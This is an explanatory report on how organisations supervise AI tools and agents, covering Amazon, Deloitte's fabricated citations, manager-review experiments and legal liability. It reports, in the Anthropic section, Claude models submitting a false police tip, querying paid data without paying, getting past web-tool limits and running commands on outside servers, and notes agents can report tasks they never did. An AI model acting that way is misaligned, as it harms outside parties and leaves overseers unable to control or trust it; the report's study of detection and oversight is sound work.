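The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

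Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote in an internal note that he planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site, according to Roytburg's summary of CNBC's reporting. This may explain the disagreement, because extra checks on critical systems, whether or not anyone had used AI, would fit both the note and Amazon's denial. But that is a guess. The reports give no start date for the sign-off rule and describe nobody working under it, so we don't know whether Amazon applied the rule or, if it did, whether the rule lasted.

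A rule like this might not have covered the wiki incident. If the engineer read the tool's advice and made the change by hand, the change might have had no label sending it to a senior engineer. A senior engineer who did receive it would have seen the change, but not necessarily the outdated page that led to it.

A senior's review could catch many of the errors that a first reviewer misses, provided they are visible in the code. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues measured in their small experiment, an intermediate programmer would miss 61% of hidden errors, and a second check by an advanced programmer would cut that to about 26% (0.61 × 0.43). The true figure would probably be higher, because the second programmer is more likely to miss an error that the first one missed.

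Reviewing AI-assisted changes can take up most of a senior engineer's day. If six engineers each submit four changes a day and one senior spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take six hours. Many seniors already spend a lot of time fixing AI's mistakes. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. Nolan suggests that juniors may feel they save more time because they don't yet see the faults they are adding.

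Careful review also takes uninterrupted time, which may be getting scarcer. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, studied 164,000 workers and found that time for focused work fell by 9% after they adopted AI tools. A senior with six hours of reviews and little quiet time has a strong reason to skim. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression of a very large company.

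Amazon could make better use of the seniors' time by having them review only changes to critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If one change in six affects such a system, the senior in the example has four to review, which takes an hour. Nobody would have to decide whether a change counts as AI-assisted.

Amazon's remark about the error's "broader impact" suggests another safeguard. A company can release each change to a small share of its servers first and reverse it automatically if orders fall. This limits the damage even when the engineer and the reviewer both believe the same wrong advice.

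### Deloitte's nonexistent sources

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia had agreed to return the final installment of its fee for a government report with apparent AI-generated errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which examined the computer systems behind automatic penalties for people on welfare. It contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic work that doesn't exist.

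The department had published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who studies health and welfare law, read it and found up to 20 errors. The first one Rudge noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside the professor's field.

In a corrected version of the report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. As far as is known, the system only helped write the report and took no actions in other software, so it was a drafting tool rather than an agent. Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

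Unlike the engineer at Amazon, the reviewers at Deloitte could easily have checked the references. Rudge knew the field well enough to find the book suspicious at a glance, but anyone could have searched a library catalog for it, and court judgments are public. At two minutes per reference, one person would need less than three and a half hours to confirm that 100 sources exist. Whoever reviewed the draft either didn't do this or didn't act on what they found.

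Reviewers may not look up a source because a reference looks like proof that someone has already found it. A junior who can't find a source will usually leave a gap or ask for help, but a language model can make up a plausible title, author and year. The department's staff also had reason to assume that a large professional firm had checked its own footnotes.

Looking up a source proves only that it exists. A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for, and a reviewer has to read at least part of it to find out. At 15 minutes each, checking 100 references this way would take 25 hours. Software can do much of the work of confirming that sources exist, which would leave people more time to read them.

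### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases where its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that its owners had restricted or charged for, and got past limits on their own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

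The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

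Before an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the company had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A monitor that checked only for broken instructions would probably have missed the tip as well.

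Nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the tip, but the police system marked it as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators. The police haven't explained why. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. That may be right, but detectives who received the tip would have had no way to know this and no contact details to follow up, so it would have wasted their time.

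At least one of the other cases came from ordinary work. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. There may be nobody waiting for the result of a test like the one that produced the tip, but here someone had asked for the work and presumably looked at it. Even so, correct statistics wouldn't reveal that the agent had obtained the data improperly, so the researcher would have needed to examine its actions as well as its results.

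Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is moving the agents its staff use for work to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but says that training alone isn't yet enough.

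Anthropic has also built software that blocked every case in the report when tested on them. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A better test would use cases the developers had never seen and count how many harmless actions the software blocked.

### Ten weeks without an alert

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The Philadelphia police say Anthropic told them on October 7, nine days later. Anthropic says it shared the finding on October 8, which may refer to a meeting held the day after the first notice. The police called the delay "in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

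Most of the 81-day delay was in detection, and a faster call to the police could have saved at most nine days. Rules that require companies to report incidents have the same limit, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The White House has issued such a rule, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). So the company had the records it needed, but nothing had drawn anyone's attention to the record of this case when it was created.

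Reading a random 1% of the records would have given staff only a 1% chance of finding this one. An alert for a particular kind of action works better. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 test runs a day and submit a form to an outside website in 50 of them. One person spending two minutes on each form could review all 50 in 100 minutes. Alerts can also tire reviewers, since most of the forms would be harmless.

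Catching a mistake quickly matters most when an agent repeats it. An agent that sends five false forms a day will have sent 360 after 72 days, but only about five if someone sees an alert and stops it the next morning. The firm then has a much better chance of correcting the information before anyone relies on it.

People who receive such forms can rarely report an error themselves, because a public tip form doesn't show that the sender was software. The agent's separate identity appears in its own firm's logs. ABC News reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them.

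### Matching the check to the error

The three errors needed different checks, and came to light in different ways.

| Case | Why people missed the error | What could have caught it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The advice rested on an outdated page | A reviewer who knew the current system | It disrupted the website |
| Deloitte | Reviewers didn't confirm that the sources existed | Looking up each reference | An outside expert read the report |
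| Anthropic | Nobody got an alert when the agent sent the form | An alert for every form sent to a real website | Anthropic reviewed past activity |

A check that catches one of these errors may miss another. Looking up the source would have exposed Deloitte's invented book, but at Amazon it would have led to a real page with wrong information. An alert about outgoing forms would not have caught either error.

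Only Amazon's error caused a failure that people were bound to notice. A false reference or a false tip can go unnoticed for months, and some are presumably never found. Firms that judge their supervision by counting outages will miss errors like those at Deloitte and Anthropic.

A firm can test for each kind of error separately. It could give the agent an outdated policy page in a sandbox, put an invented source in a draft, and have the agent send a false form to a dummy website. It would then record whether anyone noticed and how many days it took.

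## Does calling an agent an employee change how it is supervised?

Some firms give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart. Wiles and colleagues tested whether this changes how carefully managers check its work. They planted errors in documents and varied who was said to have written them. Calling the author an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" had no significant effect on average. Managers whose firms already list agents on their charts caught fewer errors when the author was called an employee, but that result comes from only about 60 people per group.

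### How common the label is

The researchers, from Boston University and the consultancy BCG, first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said AI agents appear on their firm's organization chart or work chart, a newer kind of chart that shows both people and agents.

These percentages aren't shares of all firms. Two-thirds of the respondents were directors, vice presidents or executives, and a third worked at firms with more than 5,000 employees, where agents are more common.

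Some firms also present AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers at firms that list agents on their org chart, 51% said their firm presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool, so at least a quarter reported both.

### The experiment

The experiment took place in January 2026, about a week after the survey. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part, and the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. HR managers got five job descriptions, finance managers got five budget documents, and everyone had 20 minutes to review as many as they could.

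All the managers within each field saw the same drafts, and only the introduction differed. One group read that they had recently started using an AI tool and had used it to write the drafts. A second group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined their team six months ago as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart. The third read that the author was Alex, a human employee with the same tenure and place on the chart.

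The AI labeled an employee also had a name, a reporting line and half a year of service. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established colleague, regardless of the label. But the human Alex had also served for half a year, and managers checked Alex's work no less accurately than the tool's.

The researchers scored each review in two ways. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are errors, and recall is the share of the errors that the manager flagged. Suppose a budget contains 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, of which 7 are errors. Precision is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and recall is 7 out of 20, or 35%. The F1 score combines the two:

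F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For this manager, it is 2 × 0.70 × 0.35 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.47. A perfect review scores 1.

Managers could also escalate by asking someone else to check the documents again. When escalating didn't affect their reward tickets, 97% of the tool group did so. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who escalated gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leadership.

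| Outcome | All managers, tool label | Change with AI employee label | Chart firms, tool label | Change with AI employee label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 41% | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Precision | 70% | −3 points | 70% | −8 points |
| Asked for review despite the stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to oneself | 59 | −1 | 51 | −9 |
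| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

Across all managers, no change is significant at the 5% level. The margin of error on the average F1 result is about 0.04 either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. A small effect could have gone undetected, because about a quarter of managers in the tool and human groups named the wrong author when asked afterwards.

Managers missed most of the errors under every label, though they were working under time pressure. If a firm changed only the label on its organization chart, from "employee" to "tool", its managers would still miss about six errors in ten.

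### Why 16% and 18% are different claims

At chart firms, F1 fell 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. Wiles and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a 16% reduction in "error catching", but it doesn't necessarily mean that managers caught fewer errors, because F1 also falls when they flag more passages that contain no error. If the manager in the example still catches 7 errors but flags 16 passages instead of 10, precision drops to 44% and F1 falls 17%, to 0.39.

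In the experiment, the share of errors that managers caught (recall) fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of about 19%. The share of their flags that were real errors (precision) fell by about 11% in relative terms, and F1, which combines the two measures, fell by 16%.

The widely repeated 18% figure comes from *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by three of the same researchers and another BCG colleague (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues). BCG's summary reports "18% fewer errors" in a study of more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention a subgroup. It also reports that responsibility shifted 9 points away from individuals and 8 points toward the AI. Those shifts match the results for chart firms, and the changes among all managers were much smaller, so the 18% almost certainly describes chart firms too. It is closest to the fall in recall,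 and an earlier or slightly different analysis could explain the one-point difference.

Later accounts often left out the subgroup. O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) reported the 18% as if it applied to people in general. *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Star, was more careful and said that the stated source generally made little difference.

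The researchers have revised the paper several times. The abstract of an April talk, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), reports the same 16% fall as the March version. The July version does too, according to Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Ragnar Heil, who builds AI agents, summarized the newest version by Wiles and colleagues in late November. It puts the fall at 17%, and the average effect is still not significant.

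### How much to trust the result for chart firms

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at chart firms, about 190 did, or just over 60 per label. The F1 results use only about 55 per label, because 100 managers have no score. The 22-point rise in review requests means roughly 43 managers out of 60 instead of 30.

The estimates are rough because they come from so few people. Based on the published standard errors, the true fall in F1 at chart firms could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.13, and the true rise in review requests from about 8 to 36 points.

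Statistically significant effects found in small samples also tend to be overestimates. Here, the estimated fall in F1 was 0.069, and it had to reach about 0.066 to be significant. If the true fall were only 0.03, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant fall it did find would be more than twice the true size.

Wiles and colleagues compare chart firms with other firms on 24 outcomes. The effect of the AI employee label differs significantly between the two groups on four outcomes, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. The four overlap, since recall is part of F1 and the other two both depend on the decision to ask for a review. The evidence is strongest for the rise in review requests. It is weaker for the shift in responsibility, which is significant only at the 10% level.

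The estimates also depend on the assumption that the human label had the same effect at chart firms as elsewhere. The researchers assumed this so that they could include the human group in the comparison and get more precise results. But in a separate analysis, managers at chart firms seemed to do better with the human label than with the tool label, while managers elsewhere didn't. Some of the 0.07 gap may therefore come from managers checking the human's work well rather than checking the AI employee's work badly.

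Researchers can guard against chance findings by registering in advance which groups they will compare. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) lists the planned outcomes and three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the labels: the manager's field, how often they review other people's work and how often they use AI. The public registration doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Heil writes that the split by chart was not the primary comparison the researchers registered. The result for chart firms is therefore best treated as a promising lead that needs another study.

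The pattern is more credible because the researchers asked about organization charts a week before the experiment, so the label a manager saw can't have influenced the answer. They also give a reason to expect it: "AI employee" is just a phrase to a manager who has never worked with one, but it describes something real at a firm with agents on its chart.

### Are chart firms different in other ways?

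The label each manager saw was assigned at random, but whether their firm listed agents on its organization chart was not. In the survey, 31% of managers at firms that listed agents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other managers. Managers at firms that listed agents were also less senior on average, and 71% said their own boss encouraged them to use AI, compared with 53% of other managers.

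Any of these differences might explain why the label mattered more there. Wiles and colleagues tested three possible explanations by splitting the managers according to whether they used AI daily, worked in technology or belonged to a firm with more than 1,000 employees. None of these splits reproduced the pattern, which makes AI use, industry and firm size less likely explanations. The researchers didn't report the same test for seniority or pressure from a boss, so the experiment can't show that adding an agent to a chart would make a firm's managers less careful.

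Managers at chart firms may also have learned from experience that their firm's AI employees do better work than its ordinary AI tools, which would make it reasonable to check them less. The drafts in the experiment were identical, but the managers didn't know that. However, if they had trusted ALEX-3 more, they should have felt more confident about signing off and asked for fewer extra reviews. Their confidence didn't rise, and they asked for more reviews. Emma Wiles, who led the study, told Dunham that managers don't necessarily think the agent's work is good, and are "just kind of kicking it down the road".

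### Do the extra reviews make up for weaker checking?

Most managers had caught fewer than half the errors, so asking for another review was usually the right decision. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, is more critical of the extra requests. In Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, he describes them as passing the buck and creating more work for somebody else. But at chart firms, the AI employee label improved the match between managers' requests and their performance by about 17 percentage points. Managers there checked the work less well with the label, but more of those who needed help asked for it.

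A rough calculation suggests that more frequent second reviews could make up for the additional errors the first reviewer misses under the AI employee label. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 errors in 100, and half the documents go to a second reviewer, who catches about 12 more, for a total of 49. With the AI employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30, but 72% of the documents get a second review, which catches about 19 more, also for a total of 49.

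On these assumptions, the firm gets the same quality but pays for 22 more second reviews per 100. If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and catches 30% of the remaining errors, the total caught drops to 45. Second reviewers also tend to miss the same errors as first reviewers, which would lower both totals. The experiment ended before anyone did a second review, so it can't show which case is more realistic.

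The result also depends on what it costs to ask for review. When review was free, almost everyone at chart firms asked for it under either label. If managers at a firm can easily send work to a colleague, calling the agent an employee might not increase requests, because they would already be sending nearly everything.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and who can face consequences. Managers at chart firms gave the AI system 19 of the 100 points of responsibility under the tool label and about 27 under the AI employee label, though the agent faces no consequences in either case.

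Giving an agent a human name can draw attention away from the person responsible for its work. In Krass, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager whose firm has an agent called Kevin says that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. They then look for a fault in the agent. If they asked who approved Kevin's work, they would find a person who can explain the decision and do something differently next time. Wiles similarly tells Dunham that people normally blame themselves when they make a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made the mistake.

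Managers also answer for people they supervise, so the word "employee" doesn't have to weaken responsibility. In the New York Times report that The Star republished, Wiles says managers tend to think a team member's mistake is "on me". They seem to feel the same about a tool. The experiment partly supports this. Among all managers, those who reviewed the human's work kept 56 of the 100 points for themselves, close to the 59 in the tool group. But AI employees are "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates", the researchers write, as quoted in the introduction to a repost of O'Donnell's article.

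In the newest version of the paper, the researchers compare the behavior to the children's game of hot potato, in which players pass an object on to avoid being left holding it. They suggest that asking for another review may feel safe partly because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". A firm that measures supervision by counting reviews would record an increase, even if each reviewer was relying on the next.

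Other people may judge managers more harshly than managers judge themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that pairing a person with AI can make that person seem more responsible for the result, even when the extra blame is undeserved. The two findings are compatible because the points in Wiles and colleagues' experiment are managers' own judgments. A manager could hold ALEX-3 responsible for a bad budget while other people blame the manager. Agreeing beforehand on who answers for the work would help in either case, though it wouldn't settle who is legally liable.

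### The case for treating agents as employees

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Joseph Fuller (2026) argues for treating agents more like employees than like new technology. He writes that defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation help leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines. He also expects staff to understand agents better and accept them more readily. HelixML's company blog post *Modelling the AI-Augmented Organisation* (2026) recommends putting agents on the organization chart, with an accountable human at the top, rather than using a loose swarm of agents with no fixed positions.

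There are good reasons to give an agent a role and an owner. A finance department that lists its invoice agent on its organization chart has at least recorded that the agent exists and which team it works for, which many firms have not done. BNY's digital employees each have a human supervisor and a login, which help the bank trace and stop their work.

In the experiment, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to about 69%. It didn't make them more willing to adopt AI tools, but about 90% of the tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase.

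The label may also worry staff. Managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee reported more concern about job security and less trust in how their firm would use AI, but also more optimism about it. These survey results are correlations, and firms that talk about AI employees may also be the ones replacing people. Rogelberg reports 7% more concern about losing jobs to AI and 10% less trust as effects of being in the AI employee group. But in the March paper, the label had no significant effect on managers' worries about their jobs, and the link with trust comes only from the survey.

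### Lattice's digital workers

An announcement by Lattice, a company that makes human resources software, was an early test of how people react to calling an agent an employee. On July 9, 2024, its chief executive said that customers would be able to create employee records for AI "digital workers" (Franklin, 2024, *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*). The digital workers would also appear on organization charts (Rogelberg, 2024). According to DailyAI, each would get training, goals, performance measures, suitable access to the firm's systems and "even an accountable manager".

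Critics objected online that Lattice was treating software as the equal of human staff. On July 12, three days after the announcement, the company said it would not pursue digital workers in the product. Franklin later told HR Brew that people had missed an important detail, that Lattice meant to create a new type of record specifically for AI tools.

Much of what Lattice proposed, such as limited access and a person responsible for each agent, has since become common advice. People objected to Lattice's plan because it presented these controls as employment. But customers never used the feature, so the episode doesn't show whether employee records would have improved or weakened supervision.

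### Keeping the controls without the label

A firm can give an agent a defined job, its own login, limited permissions and a named owner, the person the firm records as responsible for what the agent does, and still describe the agent as software rather than an employee. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers aren't against naming agents or putting them on an organization chart, as long as firms know how doing so may change people's behavior and manage that change.

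Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent an accountable human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing important work, and using escalation in addition to careful checking, not in place of it. These recommendations are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them. ALEX-3 already reported directly to the manager reviewing its work, and managers at chart firms still gave the agent more of the responsibility. Recording an owner's name may therefore do little unless the owner expects to answer for specific errors.

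A follow-up experiment could test this at chart firms alone. Every manager would review work from an AI employee, but half would first read that they personally had to explain any error found later. If scores varied as much as in the original experiment, the follow-up would need about 140 managers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.07 difference in F1. The original had fewer than half that many managers from chart firms under each label.

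## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

Suppose the invoice agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and prepares a $30,000 payment to the wrong one. A manager approves it, and the supplier that receives the money goes out of business before anyone notices the mistake. The firm then has to work out who on its staff is responsible, what it owes outsiders, and how much it can recover from the agent's vendor.

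The firm still owes the right supplier $30,000, whether a clerk or an agent mixed up the names. It ordered the goods and hasn't paid for them. Deciding who inside the firm is responsible is harder, because several people could have prevented the mistake.

### The people who could have prevented it

| Candidate | What they could have done | Records that would help to judge this |
|---|---|---|
| The person who gave the task | Given correct instructions and used the agent only for approved work | The instructions and the list of approved uses |
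| The manager who approved the payment | Compared the supplier's name on the order with the name on the payment | The packet as the manager saw it, and how many others came that day |
| The named owner | Measured how often the agent picks the wrong supplier, and limited its workload | Test results, earlier errors and review times |
| The team that set the permissions | Made the software block payments to any supplier not named on the order | The permissions in force that day, and who chose them |

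The person who assigned the task probably did nothing wrong if they only asked the agent to process the day's invoices. The manager was careless if they had only ten packets to check and the packet showed both names. But if they had 400, checking them all properly would have taken 20 hours, and the fault lies more with whoever set that workload. If the packet showed only the name the agent had chosen, even a manager with plenty of time might have missed the error.

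A block on mismatched suppliers would have stopped the payment no matter what the manager did. The permissions team is responsible for leaving out the block if someone told them about the risk, or if they should have seen it themselves.

### Is whoever authorized the agent responsible for everything it does?

The consultancy Bain offers a simpler rule. Whoever authorized an agent answers for everything it does, and the firm should be able to trace each of its actions to that person. The firm then knows whom to ask about a mistake even before it finds the cause. The rule also gives the person who authorized the agent a personal reason to test it before using it.

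However, the rule is unclear when several people authorize different steps. In the invoice example, an executive authorized the firm to use the agent, an employee authorized it to process that day's invoices, and a manager authorized the payment. Before anything goes wrong, a firm has to decide which of these authorizations counts.

The rule can also lead organizations to blame people who lacked the time, information or power to prevent the error. Bain concedes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, so it relies on automatic limits and warning signals. Many supervisors don't control those limits. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control (CIO Dive, 2026). A junior manager with a queue of approvals is unlikely to have more control than these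 executives.

Blaming people for errors they couldn't prevent could also make supervision worse. They would have a reason to hide mistakes, and executives could protect themselves by naming a junior employee as the person who authorized the agent.

A firm can keep most of the rule's clarity by separating the duty to answer for a mistake from the blame for it. The named owner would always have to explain what happened, stop the agent if necessary and get the damage repaired, but would be blamed only for what he or she could have prevented. If the owner had asked for a block on mismatched suppliers and an executive had refused to pay for it, the executive would be more to blame for the lost $30,000.

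PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, divides responsibility similarly for a group of agents that draft sections of internal reports. Its account appears in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's technology regulator. A "use case owner" confirms that the agents suit the purpose and remains accountable for their responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on access and controls, the developers build and monitor the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. In the case of the wrong payment, this division would make the manager answer for the check and the owner for whether the manager could do it properly. PwC's account doesn't describe a mistake, so it doesn't show whether the firm keeps to this division when something goes wrong.

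Dayos, which sells automation software, decides who must sign off based on risk. Its agent closes about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This makes the engineer responsible only for fixes they have a chance to stop. But Dayos lets the agent handle access requests without an engineer because it considers them fully reversible, even though withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read.

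### How many firms name an owner

In Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), a survey that included 1,500 IT professionals, 85% said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organization had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said the accountability was clear. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% reported named owners without clear accountability. Ivanti sells IT management software, but the contrast between the two answers is still informative.

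An earlier survey found far fewer agents with owners. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of 445 IT and security professionals said more than three-quarters of their agents had defined ownership. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey. It took place in late 2025, so some firms may have named owners since. The two surveys' questions also differed, and people asked about ownership in their own IT department may not think of agents that other departments started without permission. According to the headline of another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about, and they can't record owners for those.

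Few organizations seem to hold the person who started the agent responsible. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results of the January survey that Aembit paid for. Asked who was usually held responsible when an agent did something unintended, 28% of respondents said security or IT, 25% said developers or engineers, 18% said business or product owners, and 6% said the person who had started the agent. Another 9% said several teams shared responsibility, and 15% weren't sure. The respondents all worked in IT or security, so they may have overestimated how often their own departments take the blame. The published answers have no category for the manager who approved the action.

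### Records that lead to a person

A name in a register doesn't show what that person did. To settle who was responsible for the $30,000 payment, an investigator would need to reconstruct the following:

1. which agent prepared the payment, and which model, instructions and permissions it had at the time;
2. who started it, on whose behalf it was acting, and who owned it on that date;
3. which supplier records it retrieved, and which one it chose;
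4. what the manager saw, when they approved the payment, and under which login.

IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person, or a department. It also recommends recording each delegation of authority and whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. This becomes harder when agents start other agents. If the invoice agent passes the supplier search to a second agent, the second agent's log has to lead back to the first and from there to a person. IMDA notes that current identity-checking systems have difficulty with such chains.

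The records should come from the systems the agent used, because an agent can report completing a task it never did. The accounting system's record of which bank account received the money is better evidence than the agent's memo. Bain also recommends a tamperproof record that someone who isn't an engineer can follow. For the wrong payment, that person might be an auditor or the manager's own lawyer. The records can also protect the manager by showing that 400 packets arrived that day.

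Few organizations can confidently trace an agent's actions to those responsible. In Baron's survey, only 32% said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Although 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to whoever or whatever started them, only 25% strongly agreed. About 80% of organizations in a survey by Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, lacked mature controls for agents, such as audit trails. Respondents did not have to prove their answers in any of these surveys. A firm could test itself by picking ten of last month's payments at random and recording how long it takes to find everyone involved.

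### What courts have decided

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for someone else, and an employer is generally liable for mistakes its employees make in the course of their work. Software is not a legal person, so a court must first decide how to treat what it does. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

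In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but the airline refused it.

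Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

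The decision doesn't make a company liable for every error its software makes. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the customer reasonably relied on the result. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and cited contract terms without producing them. A firm with clear terms and records of careful testing would have a better defense. Legal scholar Hedley (2024) also cautions, in a note written that week titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that the decision is low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

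In a larger case with a similar result, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on June 9, 2026, for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, compares the question to an older one about whether a company is a publisher, which is responsible for what it prints, or a carrier like a phone company, which isn't responsible for what people say on its lines.

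Both rulings concern false information rather than an action such as ordering goods or deleting a customer's files. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is liable when agents harm consumers "wide open". US regulators may take the same view as the rulings. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Courts could still disagree with him in particular cases.

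Calling an agent's behavior unexpected may not help a firm much. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see such behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards. Firms should therefore document how they control the risk, even for agents that later exceed their limits. But these documents could hurt a firm if they show it knew about a danger and did nothing.

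### Lawyers' duty to supervise

Lawyers already have detailed rules on answering for other people's work. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt for their own lawyers, Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers and Rule 5.3 covers help from people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals.

The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on its use and supervise staff to ensure they comply, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Lawyers must review AI-assisted work, including the citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. They can adjust their review to the task, but each remains "fully responsible for the work on behalf of the client", in a passage quoted by Vaquill, which sells legal AI.

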